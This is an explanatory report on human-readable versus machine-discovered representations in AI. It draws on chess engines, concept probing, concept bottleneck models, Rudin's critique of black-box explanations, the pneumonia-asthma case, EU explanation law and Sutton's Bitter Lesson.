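# Human-readable concepts and machine-discovered representations in AI: the case for and against relying on concepts people cannot read

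## What a representation is, and what makes one readable

An AI model is a computation that turns an input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a chess position, into an output, such as a label, a reply or a move. To do this, the model converts the input into some internal form, which researchers call its representation. Engineers can design that form themselves using concepts they already have words for, such as the beak and crest that a bird-recognition program might look for first. Or they can leave the form to an automatic search that keeps whatever makes the outputs more accurate. The search usually produces long lists of numbers, and often nobody can tell what the numbers stand for. Researchers disagree about how much that matters and what to do about it. Chess illustrates the difference well because programmers have built chess programs both ways.

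### One position, scored twice

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, gave a formula that assigns any position a number, higher when White stands better. A program searches a few moves ahead and picks the move that leads to the best number, assuming the opponent will choose replies that lower it. Shannon took his terms from chess players' maxims, such as that a queen is worth about nine pawns, a rook five, and a bishop or knight three, that doubled pawns are weak, and that mobility is good. He called his weights for pawn structure and mobility rough estimates. He also listed an exposed king as a weakness, but the formula he printed has no term for it.

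With only piece values and king safety, the formula is small enough to work out by hand. King safety here is the number of a side's own pawns on the three squares directly in front of its king, and each such pawn counts 0.6 (an invented weight). White has a queen, a rook, a bishop and five pawns, for a total of 22. Black has a queen, a rook, a knight and six pawns, for a total of 23. White has three pawns directly in front of its king, and Black has one.

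score = (22 − 23) + 0.6 × (3 − 1) = −1 + 1.2 = +0.2

White is a pawn down but slightly better. Anyone who knows chess can see why, and can also predict what the program will do in other positions. Other things being equal, it will give up a pawn to lure two pawns away from the enemy king (a gain of 1.2), but not to lure away one (a gain of 0.6). In the rest of this report, a representation is "readable" when a person can name its parts and use them to predict what the model will do.

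The named part is cruder than the concept it is named after. A strong player who worries about a king counts pawns but also looks at open lines and nearby attackers. Eliot Slater pointed out in *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility* (1950), in the same year as Shannon, that skilled players' concepts are subtle and that a programmer has to cut them down to their simplest form.

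Now score the same position with a small neural network. Its input is a list of 768 entries, one for each combination of a square and a kind of piece, with a 1 where that piece stands on that square and a 0 everywhere else. The network multiplies the entries by weights and adds them up, four times over with four different sets of weights, and replaces any negative result by zero. Say the four results are 0.6, 0, 1.5 and 0.2. A last set of weights combines them:

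score = 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.9 × 0 − 0.2 × 1.5 + 1.0 × 0.2 = +0.2

Each such step is a layer, and the numbers it produces for one input are its activations. The four activations are this network's representation of the position. The arithmetic at the end is no harder than in the hand-written formula and gives the same answer, but it is less clear what the 1.5 means.

The third number came from training by optimisation, and nobody chose it. The weights start out random. A training program runs the network on a batch of positions with known outcomes, measures the error in the scores, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce that error, makes those changes, and repeats the process with another batch. No step rewards the third number for meaning anything to a chess player. A real chess network differs from this example mainly in size. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*,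 McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) studied DeepMind's self-taught chess program, whose network has a trunk of twenty blocks, each of which adds a correction to the activations it receives. They trained it for a million steps, using 4,096 positions per step, all from games the program had played against itself. One late layer holds 16,384 numbers for every position.

In version 16.1, the developers of the open-source chess engine Stockfish deleted the last of its hand-written evaluation and left the scoring to neural networks. They still choose some of the networks' inputs, but optimisation determines how the networks use them. Version 18 has extra inputs that mark which pieces are under threat, and version 19, trained on hundreds of billions of positions, has inputs for pairs of pawns.

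### Concepts, and directions that stand for them

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, define a concept as a unit of knowledge. As knowledge, it must be useful, meaning that it helps with some task, and as a unit, it must be minimal, meaning that it contains no irrelevant information. They test for both through transfer, by teaching the concept to another person or model and checking whether the learner gets better at the task. For example, someone who has grasped "beak" can find beaks on birds they have never seen. The definition doesn't require a concept to have a human name, a requirement that would settle the dispute in advance. A network could therefore hold concepts that no language has a word for.

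A concept can be spread over several of a network's activations, so researchers usually treat the activations for one input as a point in a space with one dimension per activation, and look for the concept as a direction in that space. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes the standard method. Researchers run inputs that show the concept and inputs that do not through the network, and record the activations *a* at some layer. They then fit a list of weights *c*, called the concept vector, and a constant *b* so that *a · c + b* is positive for the examples with the concept and negative for the others.

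In the toy network, suppose someone collects positions where Black's king is exposed and positions where it is sheltered, and the fit gives *c* = (1, 0, 0, 1). The sum of the first and fourth activations then represents "Black's king is exposed", though no single activation does. In the position above, that sum is 0.8. Moving the activations one unit along *c* raises the score by 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5, so the output depends on this direction. TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) makes the same check on large networks. For an image classifier, it measures the share of zebra pictures whose zebra score would rise if the activations moved slightly in the "striped" direction, and compares that share with the result for directions fitted to random pictures.

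A high TCAV score shows that stripes are related to the answer, but Yeh and colleagues point out that the most important concept may be one that nobody thought to test. The method also assumes that concepts lie along straight lines. Schut and colleagues call this a strong assumption but say that a surprising amount of evidence supports it. They accept that they may miss concepts that a network encodes in some other way.

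### Human concepts and machine concepts

In a 2022 talk reported in AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, represented human and machine knowledge as two overlapping circles. H contains people's concepts and the abilities that come with them, and M contains those of machines. The overlap, M∩H, is what people and machines share. H − M is what only people have, and M − H is what only machines have, including machine-only concepts.

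Game-playing programs offer a possible example of each region. People and AlphaZero share the values of the chess pieces. When McGrath and colleagues fitted piece weights to the network's evaluations, the weights settled near the textbook values after 128,000 training steps. "Imbalance", a term in the hand-written evaluation of an older version of Stockfish, looks more like H − M. The researchers could recover it from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the end of the trunk, and it barely helped predict the network's evaluations. Kim's example of M − H is a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's 37th move struck commentators as bizarre and turned the game. A move is not itself a concept, however, and the general idea behind this one is still unknown.

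Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, expect that most of the concepts in the overlap between the circles, which people and machines seem to share, would differ on close inspection. Their example is the "sentiment neuron", a single activation in a language model that tracked reasonably well whether a text was positive or negative. They suspect that it differs systematically from what people mean by "sentiment".

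### Readable units and readable rules

People who call a model interpretable may mean that its units are readable or that the rule combining them is. The four-number network in the toy example meets only the second condition. It combines its activations by a plain weighted sum, a rule as transparent as the hand-written formula's, but a person cannot read the activations themselves. It is just as easy to build a model that meets only the first condition, by feeding material and king safety, both named concepts that people understand, into a large neural network that produces the score.

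In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) call the two properties representation interpretability and functional interpretability. A prediction has representation interpretability if it derives only from units that are themselves interpretable. A model has functional interpretability if people can follow the function that maps those units to the answer, such as a weighted sum, a set of logic rules or a small decision tree. They concede that how large a tree can be before it becomes too hard to follow depends on the person. They work with concept bottleneck models, which predict human-named concepts first and decide from those alone, and with variants that add a side channel for information the concepts leave out. In their extreme case, the model applies a weighted sum to a side channel that already contains the answer,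 so people can follow the sum but it explains nothing about how the model reached that answer.

Strengthening one property can weaken the other. For example, a task might depend on two yes-or-no concepts, with the answer "yes" when exactly one of them holds. The two concepts determine the answer, but no weighted sum of them is right for all four combinations. A designer who insists on a weighted sum therefore has to add another input, which in a side-channel model is unreadable.

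Names alone do not make units readable, either. Each of the toy network's 768 inputs has a clear name, such as "white knight on f3", but some three thousand weights lie between the inputs and the score, so the names do not help anyone predict it. Yeh and colleagues describe a related experiment in which Kim's group trained image classifiers on photographs with captions printed on them, so that one model relied on the caption and another on the object in the picture. Fifty people were asked to work out which model was which. When they were shown maps of the pixels that had mattered most, 52% answered correctly, which is about chance, but they almost always answered correctly when shown TCAV scores for the concepts involved.

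### Four ways for a concept to be unreadable

"Nobody can read it" covers situations that call for quite different remedies. The literature has no standard way to divide them, so this report uses its own four categories, described below.

Sometimes a network represents a familiar concept that nobody has located yet. No one had located king safety in AlphaZero's activations before McGrath and colleagues looked for it. They took 100,000 positions from human games, computed the value of each human concept with hand-written code, and fitted linear probes (weighted sums much like the concept vectors above) to predict those values from the activations. They found many of the concepts this way. Material began to help predict the network's evaluations after about 2,000 training steps, and king safety only after 8,000. The remedy in such cases is to search, but a successful probe shows only that the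 information is present, and further work is needed to show that the network uses it.

Other concepts have no name but can be described at length. The toy network's third number might be high when Black's pawns stand on dark squares, White still has the dark-squared bishop and the queens are off, unless Black has a rook on an open file. No single word covers all of that. Words in one human language often lack a single-word equivalent in another, too. Hewitt and colleagues mention the Korean *jeong*, an affection that grows only over time and can have some hate in it. In a talk published as *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim says she would have to explain a good deal of Korean culture first to convey it properly. A description of that length is accurate but hard to use, because people can't build further thoughts out of a term that takes a page to state.

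A third kind can't be described well in words but can still be learned from examples. The chess concepts that Schut and colleagues extracted from AlphaZero seem to be of this kind. The researchers taught them to four grandmasters through puzzles with no labels. Their best description of one concept was roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and they warned that any label oversimplifies.

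Last, there may be concepts that people can never grasp, however good the teaching. Hewitt and colleagues point to adversarial examples, inputs in which a small and apparently meaningless change, such as one odd word in a prompt, flips a model's answer. They write that people will not be able to reason over such cases, but in the next sentence they say only that researchers have yet to work out how to do so. The evidence supports only the weaker claim, because any failure to learn a concept might be due to poor teaching or a badly chosen pupil. A world champion, for example, may learn from a dozen puzzles something a club player never will. Hewitt and colleagues themselves borrow from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky the idea that what a learner can reach depends on what that learner already knows and who is helping.

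We can't tell from an unexplained feature itself which of the four sorts it belongs to. When McGrath and colleagues split AlphaZero's activations into components without using human labels, most components in the later layers remained unexplained. These could represent a familiar concept that the researchers overlooked, such as king safety, or something no player has ever thought of.

People's recommendations depend a good deal on which sort of representation they expect to find. Those who favour building on human concepts want a model to compute named concepts from H and decide using only those, so that no decision depends on a concept people can't read. Those who favour letting optimisation find the representation accept units from anywhere in M and judge the model by its performance. Kim and her co-authors want people to learn what is in M − H, so that H grows.

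## The case for building models on concepts people supply

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should build a readable model from the start wherever a decision can seriously harm someone, as in medicine or criminal justice. Rudin argues against training a black box (a model whose internal workings people cannot follow) for accuracy and then fitting a second, simpler model to explain its decisions.

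### Why an explanation added afterwards is wrong somewhere

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a separate model that should reproduce most of the black box's behaviour. If this model reproduced all of that behaviour, people could read it and nobody would need the black box. So if the black box is still needed, the explanation must differ from it for some inputs, and for those inputs the explanation is false. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and Rudin concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

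Anyone who can run both a model and a second model that explains it can check whether their answers match on a given case. This does not show whether they match for the same reason, which is the more serious part of Rudin's complaint. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. In all the datasets Rudin worked with, age and criminal history correlate with race, so the second model could reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule that mentions only race. A defendant would then read that he counts as high-risk because he is black, although the original model did not use race.

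Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made roughly this mistake with COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the scores, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin says COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history, but she can't settle the question either, because the company keeps the formula secret. By her own account, publishing the formula would be enough to make COMPAS readable.

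She has practical objections too. COMPAS does not factor in how serious the current crime is, and she suspects many judges don't know this and so can't adjust for it. It also needs more than 130 entries per person. If clerks have an independent 1% chance of mistyping each entry, the chance that a 130-entry form contains at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

Her alternative for the same task fits in a sentence. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences, and otherwise it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS. A program called CORELS found these rules by searching for the list that minimises

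(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

With λ = 0.01, a further rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Optimisation therefore still determines much of the model, but people choose the concepts it can use and set the penalty for each added rule. A judge can see when this model predicts an arrest because someone is a 19-year-old man, and may well object.

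Rudin's argument that an explanation must be wrong applies only to explanations that are themselves models. A counterfactual explanation, such as "With $1,000 less debt you would have qualified for the loan," isn't meant to reproduce the lender's model, and it can be exactly true. Rudin objects that the smallest change may differ from one person to the next, and that such explanations don't help anyone combine the model's output with facts the model doesn't have.

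### The pneumonia model and the asthma rule

In the mid-1990s a research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the project's most accurate models, according to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). Another system trained on the same kind of data produced readable if-then rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

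Doctors regard asthma as a serious risk factor for pneumonia, but those the researchers asked thought the rule was probably true of the data. Hospitals usually put asthmatics with pneumonia straight into intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that asthmatics probably notice trouble with their breathing sooner and seek help earlier. The data recorded who had asthma and who died, but not how quickly or aggressively each patient was treated, so in a model fitted to them the effect of the treatment appeared as an effect of asthma.

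Following the rule would have taken that treatment away. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 6% of asthmatics die in intensive care, 25% would die at home, and 11% of other patients die. The data contain only the 6% and the 11%, so a model trained on them ranks asthmatics as safer to send home. Where to treat them depends on the 25%, which is missing because hospitals didn't send asthmatics home. Checking the model's accuracy on held-back patients would not have exposed the problem, because those patients had received the same care.

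The project dropped the neural networks and used logistic regression, in effect a weighted sum, where a person could change the weight on asthma by hand. Its members knew several ways to fix the asthma problem in the networks, but they reasoned that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody could list. For instance, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get aggressive treatment, which would make them look safe to send home.

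Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the old datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and fitted a more flexible model that people can still read:

log-odds of dying = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f₄₆(last feature) + terms for ten pairs of features

Each *f* is a curve that a doctor can look at. The asthma term lowered the risk again, and so did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the 1990s project had missed. The authors suspect the same cause. The odd shape of the heart-rate curve led them to discover that the hospitals had entered all normal readings as zero, so the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. A doctor can repair the asthma term by deleting it or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. *Interpretability, Then What?*, a paper on editing models to reflect human knowledge (2022), describes a cautious repair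 that gives asthmatics average risk.

Caruana and colleagues write that the neural networks had "certainly" learned the asthma rule, but they infer this from the rule-based system and report no test. Because the inputs had names, they could easily have tested this by changing the asthma entry from no to yes for the same patients and checking whether the predicted risk fell. But they would have had to think of asthma first. With the readable models, people could see the suspicious pattern without looking for it, which is the advantage that defenders of such models claim. Doctors still had to recognise the pattern as dangerous, and whether it is dangerous depends on how the model is used. Caruana points out that an insurer setting aside money for future care would want to keep the pattern, because it makes the forecast more accurate.

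### How a concept bottleneck model works

All 46 features in the pneumonia data had names before anyone trained a model, but a knee x-ray comes as pixels, and no single pixel stands for anything a radiologist would mention. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) therefore make the network compute named concepts first and then use them to produce its answer. The first part, *g*, turns the image *x* into a list of scores *ĉ* = *g*(*x*), one for each concept. The second part, *f*, computes the answer *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*) from those scores alone. Their knee model uses ten concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, to grade arthritis from 0 to 3. A second model identifies 200 species of bird from 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape.

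A smaller knee model, with all numbers invented, scores three concepts from 0 (absent) to 3 (severe). For one x-ray, the first part gives 1.0 for narrowing, 2.6 for bone spurs and 0.5 for calcification. The second part takes a weighted sum of these scores, and a result of 2 or more counts as severe arthritis.

severity = 0.2 + 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 2.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 2.2

To train such a model, people have to label each image with the right answer *y* and with the right value *c* of every concept. Training then reduces a loss with two parts, a task term for the error in the answer and a concept term for the errors in the concept scores:

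loss = (error in *ŷ*) + λ × (sum of the errors in *ĉ*)

Suppose radiologists labelled this x-ray 1 for narrowing, 0 for bone spurs, 1 for calcification and 1 for overall severity. With squared errors, the error in the final answer is (2.2 − 1)² = 1.44, and the concept errors add up to 0² + 2.6² + 0.5² = 7.01. If λ, the weight on the concept errors, is 1, the loss is 8.45. Most of that comes from the bone-spur score, so training mainly corrects that score. If λ is 0.01, the loss is about 1.51, nearly all of it from the final answer. Training can then change the bone-spur score to whatever value improves the answer, even if the score no longer tracks bone spurs. The designer can also train the two parts of the model separately, fitting the first to the concept labels alone.

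After training, the model needs no labels, but a person can still step in. Say a radiologist looks at the x-ray and sees that the supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image. She sets that score to 0, and the second part runs again:

severity = 0.2 + 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9

One correction has changed the answer from severe to not severe. The radiologist only needed to know what a bone spur looks like, not how the network's weights work. An ordinary network has no number for bone spurs that she could change. When Koh and colleagues used linear probes to look for the bird attributes in an ordinary network, the probes got about 9% of them wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. They also considered it unclear how to change an ordinary network's activations to alter only one concept.

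On the real knee data, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. But no radiologist took part in the test. A program simulated the corrections by copying in the true labels, and the bird version assumed experts who never misjudge an attribute. Koh and colleagues say that careful studies with people would be needed to show that a radiologist and a model together do better than either alone. They also found that corrections made predictions slightly worse in a knee model trained with λ = 0.01, whose concept scores no longer matched their names well.

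Named concepts can also protect a model from misleading patterns in its training data. Koh and colleagues cut birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own kind of background, so that every robin, for example, might appear against the sky. They reshuffled the backgrounds for the test. A standard network misidentified 63% of the birds, and the best bottleneck models misidentified 48%. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so the attribute appeared against many backgrounds in training, and the background didn't predict the attribute well. Koh and colleagues don't expect an arbitrary list of concepts to give the same protection.

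### Reasons owed to the people affected

A person refused a loan or sent home from hospital may feel entitled to know why, even if the reasons don't help anyone find errors. In *Transparent AI*, Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025) imagine a diagnostic tool that is wrong 2% of the time but can't explain its decisions, and a doctor who can explain their decisions but is wrong 15% of the time. They assert that most people involved would hesitate to trust the tool. They offer no survey to support this, and choosing the doctor would mean 13 more errors per hundred diagnoses.

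European law already gives people some right to an explanation of automated decisions. Rudin had found it unclear whether an explanation under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The EU Court of Justice partly answered this on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. The court suggested that an explanation of how far different personal data would have led to a different result could be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a court or regulator,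 which weighs both sides' interests.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of some decisions based on the output of high-risk AI systems in fields such as employment, education and migration. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

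The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect six days earlier. The rules for high-risk systems in these fields now apply from 2 December 2027, according to another law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The delay affects the chapter that defines such systems and sets out the duties attached to them. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so on a literal reading, the right to an explanation has applied since August 2026. But the rule that makes a system high-risk does not apply yet, so it is doubtful that anyone can rely on the right before December 2027.

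An unreadable representation could probably satisfy both requirements in many cases. The court's phrase "actually applied" does rule out the kind of explanation Rudin attacks, one that cites race when the model used age. But a lender with a black box can rerun it with a higher income and truthfully report that the applicant would have got the loan, without anyone reading the activations. This works because income is a named input. If the input is an x-ray, it may be true that different pixels would have changed the result, but the patient learns nothing from that. A bottleneck model can at least show that the result would have changed without the bone spur. The wording of Article 86 does not require anyone to be able to read the model's internals. Ramachandram and colleagues note that few regulations define what counts as a sufficient explanation.

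A readable model does not automatically meet the court's standard either. Caruana and colleagues also built a model of hospital readmissions with more than 4,000 terms, and printing them all would be the sort of complete description the court rejected. They instead list the six terms that add most to a given patient's risk. One patient, with a 93% predicted chance of returning within 30 days, had made 40 hospital visits in total and been an inpatient 19 times in the past year. Because the score is a sum of the terms, this short list is faithful to the model, though it leaves out the smaller terms.

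Rudin proposes that the law go beyond a right to explanations and ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. Her milder proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

### Who writes the list of concepts

A model that decides from a short list of concepts chosen by people is easier to check than one that decides from raw inputs. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, call a model interpretable to a user if the user, reasoning in their own terms, reaches the same result as the model for every input. Nobody can check this image by image, because even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible versions. If ten yes-or-no concepts hold everything relevant to the task, there are only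 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations to check. If the list is incomplete and every decision has to go through it, the model loses whatever information the missing concepts would have contributed.

Yeh and colleagues describe a way to measure how complete a list is:

completeness = (best accuracy from the concepts alone − chance) ÷ (model's accuracy − chance)

If a model is right 90% of the time, guessing is right 50% of the time, and the best predictor that uses only the concepts is right 70% of the time, the score is (70 − 50) ÷ (90 − 50) = 0.5. Leaving out a single concept can lower the score from 1 to 0. Suppose the answer is yes when an odd number of ten concepts are present, and each concept is independently present half the time. Knowing all ten concepts determines the answer, but knowing only nine is no better than guessing. Few practical tasks are that extreme. A designer who sees a low score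 knows to look for more concepts, but not which ones.

The pneumonia data had this kind of gap, since no feature recorded how urgently hospitals treated each patient. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests that adding the missing feature and retraining would probably correct the sign of the asthma term. Until then, the "asthma" term represents both asthma and the care that usually follows it, so a readable list can still mislead. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found a related problem with images. Concept scores traced back to the pixels did not correspond to anything meaningful there.

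Labelling also takes a lot of work. Labelling 112 attributes separately in each of 11,788 bird photographs requires about 1.3 million labels. Koh and colleagues' labels were noisy, so they took a majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data were labelled as having black wings, every crow was given that label. This makes training easier but erases real differences between birds of the same species.

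Koh and colleagues point out that some tasks are defined by their concepts. Radiologists grade knee arthritis by looking for bone spurs and narrowing of the joint, so a list of those signs leaves out little that affects the grade. This argument doesn't apply to predicting deaths from pneumonia, which no manual defines by a list of signs. Where no such standard exists, designers can ask people to compare pairs of examples and say what distinguishes them, as other researchers have done with paintings and deceptive reviews. Designers can also add a side channel that carries information the concepts omit, but then correcting a concept may not fully correct the prediction.

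Rudin's experience suggests that people don't have to get the list of concepts right the first time. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where different algorithms on the same data differed by at most 1% in performance. Because her team could read the results, they found faults in the data and false assumptions about where it came from, and fixing those improved the predictions significantly. She also argues that if a black box uses a hidden pattern, a readable model might find and use it too. But she grants that this depends on the researcher's skill in building a model flexible enough to fit the pattern and simple enough to read. The features the researcher has may also be unable to express the pattern.

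A newer reply is to have a language model write the list of concepts. In what Oikarinen and colleagues call a label-free concept bottleneck model, a program prompts a language model for features to look for in each class of image and filters the answers. A second network, trained to match pictures with text, then estimates how well each image fits each phrase, so nobody has to label the concepts by hand. This makes long lists easy to produce and may supply concepts that the designer forgot. But the concept scores now depend on a matching network that is a black box, and someone still has to check that images with a high score for "hooked beak" show hooked beaks. The language model's list will also miss any pattern that no phrase describes, just as a list written by a person would.

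## The case for letting optimisation find the representation

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton argued that building human knowledge into a program becomes a greater disadvantage as computers get cheaper. Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. His short essay is probably the best-known argument for letting optimisation find the representation.

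### The argument of "The Bitter Lesson"

Sutton starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Suppose it halves every two years. By the end of a three-year project, a fixed budget buys less than three times as much computation as at the start, so researchers get further by adding what they know about the problem. After twenty years it buys about a thousand times as much, and a method that improves with extra computation has overtaken one that doesn't. Sutton names search, which tries out many possibilities, and learning as two methods that seem to keep improving in this way.

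Sutton claims that the history of AI supports this view. Researchers build their own knowledge into a program, which is satisfying and always helps at first. Progress then levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even hold it back, until someone makes a breakthrough with more search and learning. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, some teams built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Statistical programs that did far more calculation beat them, and neural networks with still less built-in knowledge later did even better. In computer vision, researchers wrote programs that looked for edges or cylinder-like shapes, but have since replaced them with neural networks.

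The history alone doesn't explain why hand-built knowledge should stop helping. Sutton grants that researchers could combine it with more computation. He says they tend not to, because the two compete for their time and because built-in knowledge complicates a program in ways that make it harder to scale up. He also argues, without relying on the history, that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", so nobody will ever finish writing down even how people think about space or objects. He concludes that programmers should build in only methods that can discover such things.

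If he is right, adding the missing feature to the pneumonia data would only be the first of endless repairs. But some tasks, such as grading knee arthritis, require only a small part of what people know. The argument is much stronger for recognising speech or interpreting a street scene, where nobody has a nearly complete list of the concepts involved.

Sutton's most famous example is the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It is weaker evidence about representations than it looks. Deep Blue won by searching through enormous numbers of positions, and Sutton says that learning played no big part. It scored the positions it reached with a hand-written formula, similar to Shannon's but far larger, so the match showed the power of search, but people had still designed the representation. A better test would keep the search and replace only the formula,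 as Stockfish's developers did in 2020.

### How Stockfish replaced its formula

Stockfish's old scoring formula, which its developers call the classical evaluation, added up named terms. The terms in code reproduced by the University of Vermont include piece values, pawns, mobility, threats, passed pawns, space and king safety. Experts wrote the terms by hand, and the project tuned them by playing huge numbers of test games.

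On 6 August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network, of a type first used for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. According to cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021), each input stood for a combination such as "my king is on g1 and my knight is on f3". There were 41,024 of these inputs for each player's king. The first layer turned each set of inputs into 256 numbers, and three much smaller layers reduced the combined 512 numbers to 32, then another 32, and finally a single score. Nearly all of the 10.5 million weights were in the first layer. An ordinary move changes only two or three inputs, so the program could update the 256 sums instead of recomputing them. Even so, its speed fell from 100 million positions a second to about 50 million.

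None of these numbers had a name, but the network had learned from the classical engine, which scored positions using named terms. It trained on the scores that engine had reached by searching ahead from millions of positions, and learned to predict them without the search. This makes it what *Chess AI* (2021) calls a "search depth multiplier".

The developers then played the two evaluations against each other, and published the results in Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*. Over 60,000 fast games the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, for a score of 63%. Chess players convert such scores into Elo points, a scale of playing strength on which a player who is *d* points stronger can expect to score

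1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A score of 63% corresponds to a lead of about 93 points. A second match of 40,000 games, with more time and eight processor threads, gave a lead of 89. The network more than made up for halving the number of positions the engine could examine.

For the next three years the engine contained both evaluations, so anyone could compare them. In an example from Sobczyk (2021), *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957*, the two sides had the same pieces but Black had an extra pawn. The classical evaluation was −1.00, in Black's favour, while the network's was +1.54, in White's favour. The classical evaluation's middle-game terms included −0.73 for material, −0.79 for passed pawns, −0.46 for threats and +0.83 for White's greater mobility. The program could split the network's score only into about −0.57 for material and +2.12 for everything else. A player could learn from this that White's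 advantage was positional, but not what it consisted of.

Sobczyk's change also made the program print a value for every piece, which it calculated by removing the piece and running the network again. Black's pawn on h4 came out at +1.17 for White, as if Black would be better off without it, whereas the classical evaluation had counted Black's passed pawns as an asset. A chess player can guess that the pawn hurts Black by standing between Black's rook and White's king, but can't read that reason from the number.

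Stockfish's developers deleted the classical evaluation in the summer of 2023. Soszynski's *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* dates the deletion to 11 July, while the project's documentation, *Syzygy tablebases*, gives August. The first official release without it was version 16.1, on 24 February 2024, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. The developers explained in *Remove classical evaluation* that the old code made up about a quarter of the program and that the engine now used it only for positions that were almost decided. They had hoped to get ideas for new network inputs from it, but hadn't. In three tests of 100,000 games each, deleting it weakened the engine by about 2 Elo points. The documentation puts the classical evaluation some 250 Elo points behind the current networks, a gap at which it would be expected to score about 19% against them.

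To score training positions, Stockfish's developers have also replaced the hand-written terms with a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned by playing against itself.

Players lost the breakdown of the score into terms that they could compare with what strategy books had taught them. In a discussion of the deletion on the TalkChess forum, one user related such terms to the elements of strategy associated with Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion. Another complained that the network gives "pure strength, but sucks out style", since players could adjust a hand-written formula to make the engine play differently. amchess (2023), in *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, wanted an engine that could serve as a sparring partner for human players. Others replied that Stockfish is meant to be strong and that the older versions remain available. Since Stockfish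 15.1, a score of +1 has stood for a likelihood of winning instead of the value of one pawn.

Researchers still use the old terms when they want named concepts. *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (2024) used Stockfish 8, a version from 2016, to score 200,000 positions for the engine's named concepts. It then looked for matching directions in a Leela network, so that a language model could write commentary on the moves.

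### Learning from experience instead of from people

Stockfish's networks first learned from human chess knowledge and now learn from an engine that taught itself. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton expect AI in general to make a similar change. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that AI systems will acquire superhuman abilities by learning mainly from the results of their own actions, because systems that learn from human data inherit the limits of that data.

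Silver and Sutton apply this to reasoning as well. A language model can work through a problem by writing intermediate steps and reading them back, which in principle lets it carry out any algorithm. Developers have designed these steps to look like human thought. Silver and Sutton think it "highly unlikely that human language provides the optimal instance of a universal computer", and expect a system that learns from experience to find more efficient languages. These might use symbols, or lists of numbers that don't stand for words. They also argue that a system trained to reason like the people of 5,000 years ago would have explained physical events by spirits, that one trained on the experts of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics, and that each would have needed contact with the world to get further.

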